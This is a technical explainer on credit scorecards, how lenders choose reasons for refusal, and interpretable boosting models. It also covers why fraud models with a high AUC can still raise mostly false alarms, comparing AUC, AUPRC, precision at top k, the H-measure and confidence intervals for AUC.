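A scorecard is simple because it treats every input separately. One late payment lowers the score by 25 points whether the applicant has borrowed for twenty years or for two. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, make the same point about credit utilisation, the share of a borrower's card limits that is in use. A utilisation of 85% gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year record without a late payment as in a two-year record with several recent ones. Points also change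 abruptly at the edges of a scorecard's bins, so two applicants whose incomes differ by a few dollars can get different points.

Analysts can choose the bins by hand or leave the choice to an algorithm, and Poretschkin tried both. The automated version used decision trees to find the cut points and added inputs one at a time as long as they improved the predictions. The two scorecards were very similar. For example, a single payment 30 to 59 days late lowered the score by 13 points in the automated version and 14 in the manual one. Their legal status could still differ, because the EU's AI Act applies only to systems that can "infer" how to produce their outputs. Poretschkin concludes that the automated scorecard can, whereas it is unclear whether a logistic regression on hand-drawn bins does so.

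### Ranking the points an applicant lost

The lender finds the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant's points on each input with a reference and ranking the shortfalls. The example below takes five inputs and their points from Poretschkin's hand-built scorecard. The pass mark of 600 and both sets of averages are invented. The applicant uses 40% of her card limits, has made one payment 30 to 59 days late, and earns 2,800 a month. She scores 592 points, so the lender refuses her.

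| Input | Her points | Points lost against the best possible score (648) | Points lost against the average applicant (620) | Points lost against the average applicant near the pass mark (602) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card limits in use: 40% | 0 | 26 | 10 | −2 |
| Payments 30–59 days late: one | −14 | 22 | 18 | 14 |
| Monthly income: 2,800 | −3 | 8 | 3 | 2 |
| Payments 60–89 days late: none | 3 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
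| Payments 90+ days late: none | 6 | 0 | −2 | −2 |
| Total | −8 | 56 | 28 | 10 |

If the lender compares the applicant with the best possible score, the main reason for refusal is her card use, followed by her late payment. If it compares her with the average applicant, the late payment comes first and card use second. If it compares her with people who only just passed, the late payment still comes first, but low income comes second. Card use is no longer a reason because those people use their cards about as heavily as she does.

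The official commentary on Regulation B approves either average, as well as any other method whose results are substantially similar. Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, describe a reference at or near the maximum as common practice but suggest that a median would be more reasonable. When the maximum is the reference, an input with a wide range of points tends to rank high among the reasons, even if hardly anyone scores the maximum on it. In this example, the maximum gives the same two reasons as the average for all applicants, in a different order, but its result would be hard to call similar to that from the average near the pass mark.

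The choice of reference matters to her because the reasons also guide what she does next. If she cut her card use below 30%, she would gain 16 points and pass. Comparing her with near-passing applicants is lawful, but the resulting reasons omit card use and include income, even though moving up to the next income band would gain her only one point. Nair and colleagues mention another possible reference, the nearest point at which the lender would have approved the applicant. It would show her the smallest change sufficient for approval, but it differs from person to person, and its position is an estimate.

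After ranking the inputs, the lender converts the top few into reason codes. FICO (2013), which produces the FICO credit scores, publishes lists that pair each code with a short statement for the notice. The wording must still match what the model scored.

### Few defaults, noisy points

A scorecard looks equally precise in every row, but some of its points can rest on a handful of defaults. Sudjianto and Burakov (2025), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling*, give a simple formula for the uncertainty:

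variance of a bin's WoE = 1 ÷ number of good borrowers + 1 ÷ number of defaulters

The bin with 933 good borrowers and 201 defaulters has a standard error (the square root of the variance) of 0.08. At a coefficient of 0.8, the 95% range is about 3.5 points either way, which is tolerable. A low-risk bin with 500 borrowers, just enough to satisfy the 5% rule, of whom five defaulted, has a standard error of 0.45 and a range of about 20 points either way, enough to double or halve the odds. Three more defaults would have lowered everyone's score in the bin by 11 points. Extra good borrowers would barely narrow this range, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of defaults.

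The formula also helps to judge the odd reversal for income. The two lowest income groups had 1,236 and 1,306 defaults, and their WoEs differ by 0.04. The standard error of that difference is also about 0.04, so the reversal could easily be chance. The one-direction rule did no harm there and probably removed some noise.

The problem is much worse for fraud. A bin with 5% of the 2013 card data would hold about 14,240 payments, of which about 25 would be frauds at the average rate. At the 2024 European rate, it would hold about two frauds, and the 95% range for its odds would run from just over a quarter of the estimate to just under four times the estimate. A minimum bin size is therefore a poor safeguard when events are rare, and a minimum number of positives per bin would be better.

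Inputs with many categories, such as occupation or type of shop, have the same difficulty, because some categories contain very few cases. If a category has no defaults, its WoE is infinite. Raymaekers and colleagues avoid this by adding a small constant. They then pull each category's default rate towards the overall rate, more strongly when the category's own rate is less certain. Suppose 4 out of 20 borrowers in some occupation defaulted, a rate of 20%. If the method moves this halfway to the overall 6.7%, borrowers in that occupation lose 18 points instead of 29. Analysts more often merge small categories by judgement, which Raymaekers and colleagues consider somewhat arbitrary.

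Sudjianto and Burakov (2025) warn that very fine bins can also inflate an input's information value, because chance differences between good borrowers and defaulters look like predictive power. An analyst who ranks inputs by information value may then choose those with the least reliable points.

### Overlapping inputs and too many of them

Even a linear model becomes hard to interpret when its inputs overlap. Suppose a scorecard contains two inputs that record the same late payment, each with a WoE of −1.10. The regression could give them coefficients of 0.8 and 0, 0.4 and 0.4, or 1.2 and −0.4. The applicant loses 25 points in every case and the predictions are identical, but the reasons for refusal can differ. With the first pair, the late payment appears as one large reason. With the second, it appears as two smaller reasons of 13 points each, which might rank below another reason. With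 the third, one input subtracts 38 points and the other adds 13 for the same late payment.

*A Vertical Federated Learning Method for Interpretable Scorecard* (2020) explains that a scorecard can't be read in the usual way when a coefficient's sign is reversed, because a riskier bin then earns more points. Analysts either remove inputs with reversed signs or force all the coefficients to have the expected sign. Some also drop inputs that the others can largely predict. Poretschkin's automated scorecard used a common cutoff, which removes an input only when the others account for more than 90% of its variation, so a good deal of overlap can remain.

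Sudjianto and Burakov's 2026 simulation shows how much overlap matters, using an artificial population in which they could calculate every borrower's true risk. On its own, utilisation below 20% lowered the log odds of default by 1.71. Once the rest of the record was known, it lowered them by an average of 0.49 for borrowers whose oldest account was at least four years old and by 0.12 for those with shorter records. Low utilisation is mostly a sign that a borrower is not under financial stress, which the absence of late payments already indicates. A scorecard can reduce the 1.71 by multiplying it by a coefficient, but it applies the same coefficient to both groups.

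Some inputs are tied together by arithmetic. Utilisation is the card balance divided by the limit, so changing one of the three always changes at least one other. Sudjianto and Burakov treat all three as a single block when they calculate reasons. This avoids comparing the applicant with a person who couldn't exist. But the lender has to give a more specific reason than "cards" in a notice, and the block's total doesn't show whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

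Whether a person can read a model depends as much on the number of inputs as on the model's form. If an applicant misses the pass mark by 40 points and the loss is spread evenly over 200 inputs, any four reasons account for only 2% of the gap. The lender could state four reasons truthfully, and the applicant could fix all of them and still be far from approval. Monedo, the microlender with 2,409 inputs per applicant, could not have explained even a purely linear model on a page.

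### One curve per input: additive models and the EBM

An additive model replaces the few bins of a scorecard with a curve for each input and adds the results:

log odds of default = intercept + f₁(input 1) + f₂(input 2) + …

The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is an additive model that builds its curves from small decision trees. The curves can take whatever shape fits the data, and a higher total means more risk, the opposite of a scorecard. *Accuracy, Interpretability, and Differential Privacy via Explainable Boosting* (2021) describes the procedure. The algorithm begins with no curves, so every borrower has the same predicted risk. It grows a small tree that uses only the first input, say utilisation, to predict the remaining errors, and adds a small part of the result to the utilisation curve. It then does the same for each of the other inputs in turn, each time predicting the errors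 that are left, and repeats the whole cycle many times.

Ordinary gradient boosting can use several inputs in the same tree, which makes its trees hard to disentangle. In an EBM each tree uses only one input, so all the utilisation trees add up to a single curve with many small steps. Training takes the inputs in turn and makes a small update for each. This stops the first of two overlapping inputs from being assigned all of their shared effect, though the split still depends partly on the method. According to *Pushing the Boundaries of Interpretability* (2025), the final curves are averages over several models, each trained on a different part of the data. Averaging removes some of the noise, but where defaults are scarce, a bump in the curve may still be due to chance.

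A person can use the finished curves much like a scorecard. *Estimate Deformation Capacity of Non-Ductile RC Shear Walls using Explainable Boosting Machine* (2023), a structural engineering paper, compares them to lookup tables. The curves also provide reasons for a refusal. Nair and colleagues show that an input's contribution is the height of its curve at the applicant's value minus the height at the reference value. This difference is exact for that reference and involves no approximation of the model.

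An EBM can also include terms for pairs of inputs, so a late payment no longer has to affect every applicant's score equally. Ten inputs form 45 possible pairs. Once the single-input curves are finished, a screening method called FAST ranks the pairs, and the analyst decides how many to keep. Each pair's term is a grid of values, which *Missing Values and Imputation in Healthcare Data* (2023) suggests displaying as a heatmap.

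A pair term complicates the reasons for refusal because its effect belongs to two inputs. Nair and colleagues split that effect between the inputs by averaging. Suppose a pair term adds 0.6 to the log odds of default for someone with high utilisation and a late payment, 0.2 for high utilisation alone, 0.1 for a late payment alone, and nothing for the reference applicant, who has neither. High utilisation adds 0.5 if the late payment is already present and 0.2 if it isn't, so its share is the average, 0.35. The late payment's share is 0.25 by the same calculation, and the two shares add up to 0.6. Each share is then added to the contribution from that input's own curve.

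Part of the utilisation curve can move into a heatmap without changing any prediction, so the same model can be drawn as several different sets of curves and heatmaps. *Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) describes this as a known weakness of additive models with pairs. Software usually settles it by a convention, such as keeping in the heatmap only what the single curves can't express. Even then, the utilisation curve doesn't show the variable's full effect if utilisation also appears in six heatmaps. A model is readable with a few pairs, but probably not with all 45.

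### Short rules in a logistic model

Penalised logistic tree regression achieves the same kind of flexibility by deriving rules from very small decision trees and using them as inputs to a logistic regression.

The algorithm first grows a one-split tree for each input, which yields a yes-or-no question such as "Is utilisation above 60%?" It then grows a two-split tree for each pair of inputs, which can yield "Is utilisation above 60% and the credit history shorter than three years?" The answers become the inputs of a regression. Because there are far too many of them, the regression penalises large coefficients in a way that sets most coefficients to exactly zero. The final model contains only the questions with nonzero coefficients.

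Each surviving rule is an ordinary sentence with a weight. A rule that lowers the log odds of repayment by 0.69 subtracts 20 points on the scale used above. A credit officer can therefore read the model as a scorecard with a few combined conditions, and can object to a rule that makes no sense.

A single input's overall effect is harder to see. Utilisation, for example, might appear in five rules with different thresholds, and its effect is the sum of those that apply. When an applicant triggers a rule about utilisation and length of history, the lender also has to decide which of the two to give as the reason for refusal. Many candidate rules are near-duplicates, and the penalty tends to make the regression keep one of them almost by chance, so a new sample of borrowers may produce a different list with similar predictions. A rule that covers few defaulters is as noisy as a thin bin. The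 number of candidate rules also grows quickly with the number of inputs. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and Monedo's 2,409 form about 2.9 million.

In *The dual quest for interpretability and performance in credit scoring*, De Lange, Bogaert and colleagues propose a related design that combines straight lines and smooth curves with rules from tree ensembles. It suits inputs with gradual effects, which yes-or-no rules alone can only approximate with many steps.

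### Gradient boosting with monotonicity constraints

The last design keeps a full boosted model, with hundreds of trees that can combine many inputs, and restricts only whether the predicted risk can rise or fall as a given input increases. For example, the lender can require that predicted risk never falls as utilisation rises, with all other inputs held fixed.

Koklev describes how three widely used boosting programs enforce this constraint. XGBoost and LightGBM restrict both the splits and the values of the leaves, which are the ends of a tree's branches. For example, they reject a split at 60% utilisation if the side with higher utilisation would have the lower risk. If the values are in the right order, say −0.10 below 60% and +0.20 above it, the programs can use the midpoint, 0.05, as a boundary. No later leaf on the low side may exceed 0.05, and none on the high side may fall below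 it. Without the boundary, a later split on income could give some low-utilisation borrowers a higher risk score than similar borrowers with higher utilisation. Each tree then satisfies the constraint, so their sum does too. CatBoost uses symmetrical trees and adjusts the leaf values at every step to keep them in the right order.

Someone has to choose the directions. Koklev relied on economic reasoning, earlier research and the training data, and left an input unconstrained if the evidence was mixed. It is also necessary to check how the data are coded, since a constraint on a scale that runs backwards would force the model to be wrong. (How much accuracy the constraints cost is a question for a later section.)

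The constraints guarantee only the direction in which each constrained input can move the estimated risk. This helps when giving reasons for refusal, because the lender will never have to tell an applicant that she was refused for missing too few payments. But the model is still a black box, because the constraints don't show how much an input matters, or for whom. Ten percentage points more utilisation might change one applicant's estimated risk considerably and another's not at all, and nobody could discover this by reading several hundred trees.

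The lender therefore needs a computer to work out the reasons for a refusal under this model. One method starts with an approved applicant's record, swaps in the refused applicant's values one group of inputs at a time, and records how the score changes after each swap. These changes depend on the order of the swaps, so the method averages them over every possible order. With six groups of inputs, this takes 64 runs of the model for each approved applicant in the comparison.

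Sudjianto and Burakov applied the method to a boosted model in their 2026 simulation, where the choice of reference mattered even more than in the scorecard example. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had just passed, chosen either at random or for their resemblance to the applicant. Switching between these two groups changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the fitted model with the true risk formula changed it for only about 7%, so the choice of reference affected the reasons more than the model's errors did.

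The main reason given for one applicant changed with the comparison group, although the applicant and the model stayed the same. This example was chosen because the change was so large. The applicant had an account more than 90 days overdue and used 53% of the available card limits. Randomly chosen people also used 53% on average, but only about half had ever paid late, so comparison with them made the overdue account the main reason. The people who resembled the applicant had all paid late and used 27% of their limits on average, so comparison with them made card use the main reason.

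In the random comparison, the same applicant's credit history of more than 24 years also counted against them. Sudjianto and Burakov had designed the population so that a short history lowered the risk of people with high card use, and the model had learned this correctly. Constraining the model so that a longer history never raised the predicted risk would have prevented this confusing reason, but it would also have made the model fit that population less well.

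## Why can a fraud model with a high AUC raise mostly false alarms?

Researchers usually compare scoring models, from scorecards to boosted trees, by their AUC. According to the Fraud Detection Handbook's *Summary* of its chapter on performance measures, it is the most widely used measure in fraud detection. The AUC measures how well a model ranks frauds above genuine payments. It doesn't account for how rare fraud is or how many payments a team can flag, and the share of false alarms depends heavily on both.

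### The ROC curve and the area under it

A fraud model gives every payment a score and flags those that score above a threshold. Each threshold produces its own recall and false positive rate (FPR). The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots recall against the FPR for all thresholds. It starts at the bottom left, where the threshold is so high that the model flags nothing, and ends at the top right, where the model flags everything. The AUC is the area under this curve, which is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking. It is also the chance that a randomly chosen fraud has a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine payment.

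The AUC does not depend on the base rate, because neither recall nor the FPR does, so the common complaint that imbalance inflates the AUC is wrong. If someone deleted nine in ten genuine payments at random, the AUC would stay the same apart from chance variation. Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) confirmed this in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, using simulated scores for three models of different skill. They repeated each simulation of 10,000 cases 1,000 times, and each model's median AUC was the same whether positives made up 1%, 10% or 50% of the cases.

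Most of the area under the ROC curve comes from thresholds no fraud team would use. False positive rates below 1% take up a hundredth of the horizontal axis, so they can contribute at most 0.01 to the AUC. A model that scores 1% of genuine payments above every fraud, but ranks every fraud above the other 99%, has an AUC of 0.99. In a million payments with the fraud rate of the 2013 card data, an investigator working down from the top of that model's list would check 9,983 genuine payments before reaching the first fraud.

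Real models are rarely that extreme. But a false positive rate between 20% and 30% would mean at least 200,000 alerts per million payments, and the AUC gives that range ten times the weight of the range from 0 to 1% because it is ten times as wide on the ROC curve's horizontal axis.

### From the false positive rate to precision

Precision, the share of alerts that are frauds, follows from three numbers: the base rate *p*, the recall *R* and the false positive rate *F*. Among *N* payments there are *pN* frauds, and the model flags *pRN* of them. There are (1 − *p*)*N* genuine payments, and it flags (1 − *p*)*FN* of those. Dividing the flagged frauds by all the alerts removes *N*:

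precision = *pR* ÷ (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*)

The table applies this to a million cases and a model with a recall of 90% and an FPR of 1%.

| Base rate | Positives | Positives caught | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.7% (Give Me Some Credit) | 67,000 | 60,300 | 9,330 | 87% |
| 0.172% (2013 card data) | 1,720 | 1,548 | 9,983 | 13% |
| 0.068% (remote card payments, Europe, 2024) | 680 | 612 | 9,993 | 6% |
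| 0.015% (all card payments, Europe, 2024) | 150 | 135 | 9,999 | 1% |

The number of false alarms barely changes from row to row because most cases in each row are negative. Precision falls because there are fewer positives to find. A model with this recall and FPR could easily have an AUC of 0.98 in every row.

The same formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an alert is a fraud equal the odds before the model scores the payment, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), multiplied by *R* ÷ *F*. This model is 90 times as likely to flag a fraud as a genuine payment, so an alert multiplies the odds by 90. In the 2013 card data, the odds rise from 1 to 580 to only about 1 to 6. For half its alerts to be frauds at the same recall, the model would need an FPR of 0.155% on those data and about 0.014% at the 2024 European rate.

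Even a much better model can raise mostly false alarms. Hand, Christen and Ziyad (2024), in *Selecting a classification performance measure*, describe a model that correctly classifies 99% of frauds and 99% of genuine payments. If one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, 91% of the model's alerts are false.

Accuracy is as useless for fraud as it is for defaults. At the 2013 fraud rate, it is about 98.98% for the model in the table and 99.83% for one that flags nothing, because it counts a missed fraud and a false alarm as equally bad. Flagging a payment with a fraud probability below 50% therefore lowers expected accuracy, even if a cheap phone call would settle the matter. Hand and colleagues cite a review of published tests of classification methods in which about 97% of the results were error rates, which equal one minus accuracy.

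### The precision-recall curve

Many researchers plot precision directly because it is what investigators experience. The precision-recall curve shows precision at each level of recall, and the area under it is called the AUPRC. Software often estimates this area as average precision, which is the mean of the precision values at each fraud in the ranked list. If a list contains two frauds, ranked 2nd and 100th, precision is 1 in 2 at the first and 2 in 100 at the second, so the average precision is 0.26.

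Random scores give a precision of about the base rate at every level of recall, so the baseline for the AUPRC is the base rate rather than 0.5. An AUPRC of 0.30 is no better than chance on the German Credit data, where 30% of borrowers are bad risks. On the 2013 card data, the same value is 174 times the baseline.

Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the baseline from the AUPRC, dividing the AUPRC by the baseline, and rescaling it between the baseline and 1, but the corrected values still changed with the base rate. The base rate affects precision more at some points on the curve than at others, so its effect on the area under the curve depends on the curve's shape, which differs between models.

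AUPRC values can therefore change over time even within one firm. *Turning the Tables* (2022) describes data on fraudulent bank account applications in which the monthly fraud rate varied between 0.85% and 1.5%. The baseline would nearly double between the lowest month and the highest, and the AUPRC would rise with it, even if the model were equally good at telling fraudsters from honest applicants in both months.

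An artificial fraud rate in the test data distorts precision more. *FraudTransformer* (2025) used payments from the bank HSBC, after removing enough genuine ones to bring the fraud rate in the test data to about 43%, partly to conceal the true rate. At that rate, the model in the table above would have a precision of 98.5%. The sample can still be used to compare how well models rank payments, which was the study's purpose, but its precision figures don't apply to live payments. Anyone who knows the true fraud rate can calculate a realistic figure by putting it into the formula for precision with the measured recall and FPR.

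### Is AUPRC better when positives are rare?

Saito and Rehmsmeier's *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015) helped popularize the advice to prefer precision-recall curves for imbalanced data. They simulated models that differed in how well they ranked the highest-scoring cases, a difference the full AUC can fail to show. Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in the latest large comparison, *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*. They used three datasets: the 2013 card data, yeast proteins (1.35% positives) and ozone levels (about 3%). On each, they trained four kinds of model, once on the original data and once with each of four oversampling methods, which add artificial positives to the training data. They then ranked the 20 combinations by five measures.

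Two of these measures, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) and F2, need a threshold. MCC is the correlation between the predicted and actual labels, and F2 combines precision and recall, with more weight on recall. The fifth measure, the H-measure, is based on the costs of errors. The table shows how closely the rankings agreed, using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

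| Rankings compared | Card fraud | Yeast | Ozone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC and AUPRC | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| AUC and F2 | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.19 |
| AUC and MCC | 0.05 | 0.04 | −0.25 |
| AUC and H-measure | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| F2 and MCC | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.64 |

Logistic regression on the card data is the most striking example. Without oversampling, it caught 92 of the 148 frauds in the test set and raised 15 false alarms. With one oversampling method, it caught 130 frauds but raised 2,019 false alarms, and with another, it caught 132 but raised 6,595. The AUC rose from 0.953 to 0.968 in both cases, while the MCC fell from 0.73 to 0.23 and 0.13 respectively. Imani and colleagues conclude that the AUC should not be the main measure for such data. They recommend MCC and F2, supplemented by AUPRC and the H-measure.

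But the AUPRC of these three models hardly changed either, at 0.708, 0.705 and 0.711. (The paper's summary reports a fall from 0.821, but that figure belongs to a different model, the random forest.) The extra false alarms arose because the researchers kept the threshold fixed after oversampling raised the scores. The ranking was about as good as before, so a higher threshold would have removed most of the extra false alarms. The example is a good reason to check results at the threshold a team will use, but it doesn't show that AUPRC is better than AUC.

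The AUC compares only positives with negatives, so Imani and colleagues are also mistaken when they explain its weakness by saying that comparisons between pairs of negatives dominate it. The low agreement on the yeast data may be largely due to chance. Only about six of the 20 positives were in the test set, so catching one more changes recall by 17 percentage points.

The criticism is still partly right, because when every model's AUC is near the upper limit, small differences in AUC can hide large differences in performance on the top-scoring payments, which are the ones investigators check. On the card data, the AUCs of all 20 combinations lay between 0.93 and 0.98, whereas the AUPRCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.84.

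McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that imbalance is the wrong basis for choosing between the two areas. They express both as averages over the positives. For each fraud, they set the threshold *t* at that fraud's own score and find the FPR there:

AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − *p*) × average of [FPR(*t*) ÷ share of all payments scoring above *t*]

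For a given dataset, 1 − *p* is fixed, so the division is the important difference. Few payments score above a high threshold, so the divisor is small there and false alarms count heavily. False alarms count less at a low threshold, where the divisor is larger, whereas the AUC gives them the same weight at every threshold.

McDermott and colleagues consider a model that corrects one mistake by swapping a fraud with the genuine payment ranked immediately above it. They prove that the swap raises the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the list, but raises the AUPRC more near the top. In a list whose only two frauds rank 2nd and 100th, moving the first fraud up one place raises the average precision from 0.26 to 0.51, while moving the second up one place adds about 0.0001. Whether this emphasis on the top of the list is right depends on how the firm will use the scores.

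Choosing a model by AUPRC can also be unfair. Suppose positives are much rarer in group A than in group B, and the model is well calibrated for group A. McDermott and colleagues prove that, as group A's base rate approaches zero, the correction that raises the AUPRC most will almost certainly be within group B. In a simulation with base rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly tried small random changes to the ranking and kept the best. Choosing by AUPRC improved the ranking for the group with the higher base rate and worsened it for the other, while choosing by AUC improved it for both.

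The evidence from real data is weaker. In four public datasets, divided by sex and by race, the results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates, but the bias grew as the base rates diverged. Default rates can differ between groups of borrowers, so a lender that selects its model by AUPRC should at least check how well the model ranks borrowers within each group.

McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers that claimed AUPRC was better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only works that don't make the claim. They recommend AUC when the application is unknown, when missed positives are very harmful, or when fairness between groups matters. They recommend AUPRC when false alarms are the more harmful error and fairness is not a concern. In card fraud, a missed fraud usually costs more than a telephone call, which favours AUC, but a team that can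 make only 100 calls a day needs the highest-scored transactions to be frauds, which favours AUPRC.

### Matching the measure to the decision

A team that knows how it will use the scores can choose something more specific than either area.

| Measure | Decision it fits | Does the base rate affect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recall at a fixed FPR | Refusing applications or payments automatically, with a limit on how many honest customers are turned away | No |
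| Precision among the top *k* alerts | Giving investigators a fixed number of cases each day | Yes |
| Partial AUC | Comparing models before the threshold is set, when only low FPRs are affordable | No |
| Money saved | Deciding whether to use a model and where to set its threshold | Yes |
| H-measure | Comparing models when the costs of errors are known only roughly | Yes |
| AUC, with a check of calibration | Comparing credit models that a lender may use at many different thresholds | Not the AUC |

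Banks commonly judge fraud models for account applications by their recall at a fixed false positive rate. *FairGBM* (2022) describes a large European bank where the model could wrongly block at most 5% of legitimate applicants, because the bank did not want to lose them as customers. *FiFAR* (2023) points out that such a limit implies a view about the relative cost of false alarms and missed frauds, even if nobody has stated one. Most alarms can still be false under this limit. If 1% of applications are fraudulent and the model wrongly refuses 5% of the rest, at most 17% of the people it refuses are fraudsters, even if it catches every one. The limit is also an average across all applicants, so the rate can be higher for some groups. *FiFAR* reports that models trained on a public version of this kind of data tend to raise more false alarms for applicants aged 50 and over.

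Some teams fix the recall instead. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (2017) used card data from the bank BBVA, with about 1,000 genuine payments per fraud, and compared precision at a threshold that caught more than 89% of frauds. This suits a firm that has promised to keep fraud below a certain level and wants as few false alarms as possible.

The natural measure for a team of investigators is precision among the *k* alerts they can check in a day. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Precision top-k metrics* recommends counting cards rather than payments, since an investigator who calls a cardholder reviews all the card's recent payments. Five alerts on one stolen card then count as one success. The result also depends on the amount of fraud that day. If *k* is 100 and thieves have used only 60 cards, precision can't exceed 60%, so a fair comparison between models has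 to use the same days.

The partial AUC measures the area under only the left-hand part of the ROC curve, up to a chosen FPR. Richardson and colleagues used a limit of 10% and rescaled the area so that random ranking still scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. In their simulations, the partial AUC distinguished between models that had the same full AUC but different rankings at the top, and unlike the AUPRC, it did not change with the base rate. A limit of 10% is much too high for card payments, but 1% or less would be reasonable. With a limit of 1%, the imaginary model that ranked 9,983 genuine payments above the first fraud has a rescaled partial AUC of just under 0.5, compared with a full AUC of 0.99.

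Whether a precision of 13% is acceptable depends on costs and savings as well as these measures. Suppose each alert costs €5 to investigate and each fraud caught saves €76, the average value of a fraudulent card payment in Europe in 2024. Alerts then save more than they cost if precision is above 6.6%. At the 2013 fraud rate, the model in the first table would save about €118,000 per million payments and cost about €58,000 in investigations. At the 2024 rate for all cards, it would save about €10,000 and cost about €51,000. A model that raises mostly false alarms can therefore be worth using, but with the same recall and FPR it can lose money when fraud is rarer.

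Real costs are harder to measure, since they depend on annoyed customers, lost sales and the further frauds that blocking a card prevents. The Handbook describes the full cost structure as difficult or even impossible to determine. *SR-Fraud* (2026) uses a simpler measure, dollar-weighted recall, the share of total fraud value that the model blocks. If a model blocks one fraud of $1,000 and misses nine of $10 each, its ordinary recall is 10% but its dollar-weighted recall is 92%. This measure ignores false alarms, so it has to be read together with precision.

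The H-measure is for cases in which the costs are uncertain but not unknown. The statistician David Hand devised it because the AUC contains a hidden assumption about costs. Hand and Anagnostopoulos (2012), in *A better Beta for the H measure of classification performance*, explain that if each model's thresholds are chosen to minimise cost, the AUC is equivalent to averaging over a range of possible cost ratios, but the range differs from model to model. That makes no sense, because the cost of a telephone call doesn't depend on which model prompted it. The H-measure uses the same range for every model. If a false alarm costs *c* and a missed fraud costs 1 − *c*, the average cost per payment is:

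*c*(1 − *p*)*F* + (1 − *c*)*p*(1 − *R*)

For each value of *c*, the calculation finds the threshold with the lowest cost. It then averages these lowest costs, giving more weight to the more plausible values of *c*, and rescales the result so that a perfect model scores 1.

The user must choose the weights. Hand's original default centred them on equal costs for the two errors, which Hand and Anagnostopoulos later judged unsuitable for heavily imbalanced data. Their new default gives most weight to *c* = *p*, which at the 2013 fraud rate treats one missed fraud as being as bad as 580 false alarms. Imani and colleagues used the old default and described it as neutral. Neither default is close to the example above, in which a missed fraud costs about as much as 15 false alarms. Hand and Anagnostopoulos encourage users to supply their own estimate. *The VOROS* proposes another measure based on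 the ROC curve for people who can state only a range of costs.

MCC and F2, which Imani and colleagues recommend, also involve trade-offs that users may not notice. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (2025) warns that the trade-offs in MCC, balanced accuracy and F1, which is closely related to F2, shift with the base rate. The trade-off is easiest to work out for balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of negatives classified correctly. It stays the same if recall and FPR both rise by one percentage point. In a million payments at the 2013 rate, that means accepting 9,983 more false alarms to catch 17 more frauds, or about 580 false alarms per fraud. At a base rate of 6.7%, it means accepting about 14 more false alarms for each extra default caught.

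In credit, the ordinary AUC is less misleading. A lender may refuse 10% or 20% of the applicants who would have repaid, so a larger part of the ROC curve is relevant, and precision is tolerable at a base rate of one in fifteen. The AUC still depends only on the ranking, so a lender has to check calibration separately.

### How much can 98 frauds show?

If a researcher sets aside a fifth of the 2013 card data for testing, the test set has about 57,000 payments but only about 98 frauds. The usual formula for the uncertainty of an AUC comes from Hanley and McNeil. With *A* for the AUC, *n*₁ for the number of positives and *n*₀ for the number of negatives, it is:

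variance = [*A*(1 − *A*) + (*n*₁ − 1)(*Q*₁ − *A*²) + (*n*₀ − 1)(*Q*₂ − *A*²)] ÷ (*n*₁*n*₀)

where *Q*₁ = *A* ÷ (2 − *A*) and *Q*₂ = 2*A*² ÷ (1 + *A*). When negatives vastly outnumber positives, this is close to *A*²(1 − *A*) ÷ [(1 + *A*)*n*₁], so the number of genuine payments hardly matters. For an AUC of 0.98 and 98 frauds, the standard error is about 0.01, and the 95% range runs from about 0.96 to 1.00. A credit test set of 30,000 borrowers with 2,000 defaults and an AUC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.006, although it is only about half the size.

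The formula is a good approximation. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* compared it with DeLong's method, which uses the actual scores, on 40 chemical datasets. The two methods agreed closely except on the two datasets with the fewest positives, eight and sixteen.

If two models had separate test sets of this size, the standard error of the difference between their AUCs would be about 0.014, so a gap of less than 0.028 could easily be chance. Testing both on the same payments is more informative, because a fraud that is hard for one model is often hard for the other and this shared luck cancels out:

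variance of the difference = SE₁² + SE₂² − 2*r* × SE₁ × SE₂

Here *r* is the correlation between the two AUC estimates. If *r* is 0.8, the standard error of the difference falls to about 0.006, and a gap of a little over 0.012 would be convincing. A reported improvement from 0.980 to 0.985 would still be too small. DeLong's test estimates the correlation from the scores. A bootstrap test also accounts for the correlation, by randomly resampling the test payments many times and recalculating both AUCs on each sample.

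Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated that a study needs 909 positives and 909 negatives to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in AUC from 0.80 to 0.82 if the two tests' results are strongly correlated (0.8). If the correlation is weak (0.3), it needs 2,807 of each. Many credit datasets are large enough for this, but the 2013 card data contain only 492 frauds, which is too few.

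Recall is even noisier, because each of the 98 frauds changes it by about one percentage point. Suppose one model catches 80 of them and another catches 84. The comparison depends only on the frauds that one model catches and the other misses. If there are eight of these, the second model catches six and the first catches two. Two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 29% of the time.

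Trying many models makes false discoveries more likely, because luck usually accounts for part of the best result among 20 models. Hand and colleagues add that testing one trained model doesn't test the method used to train it. The same algorithm might rank differently if it were trained on different payments, and a comparison based on a single training run doesn't measure that variation.

### Testing on later payments

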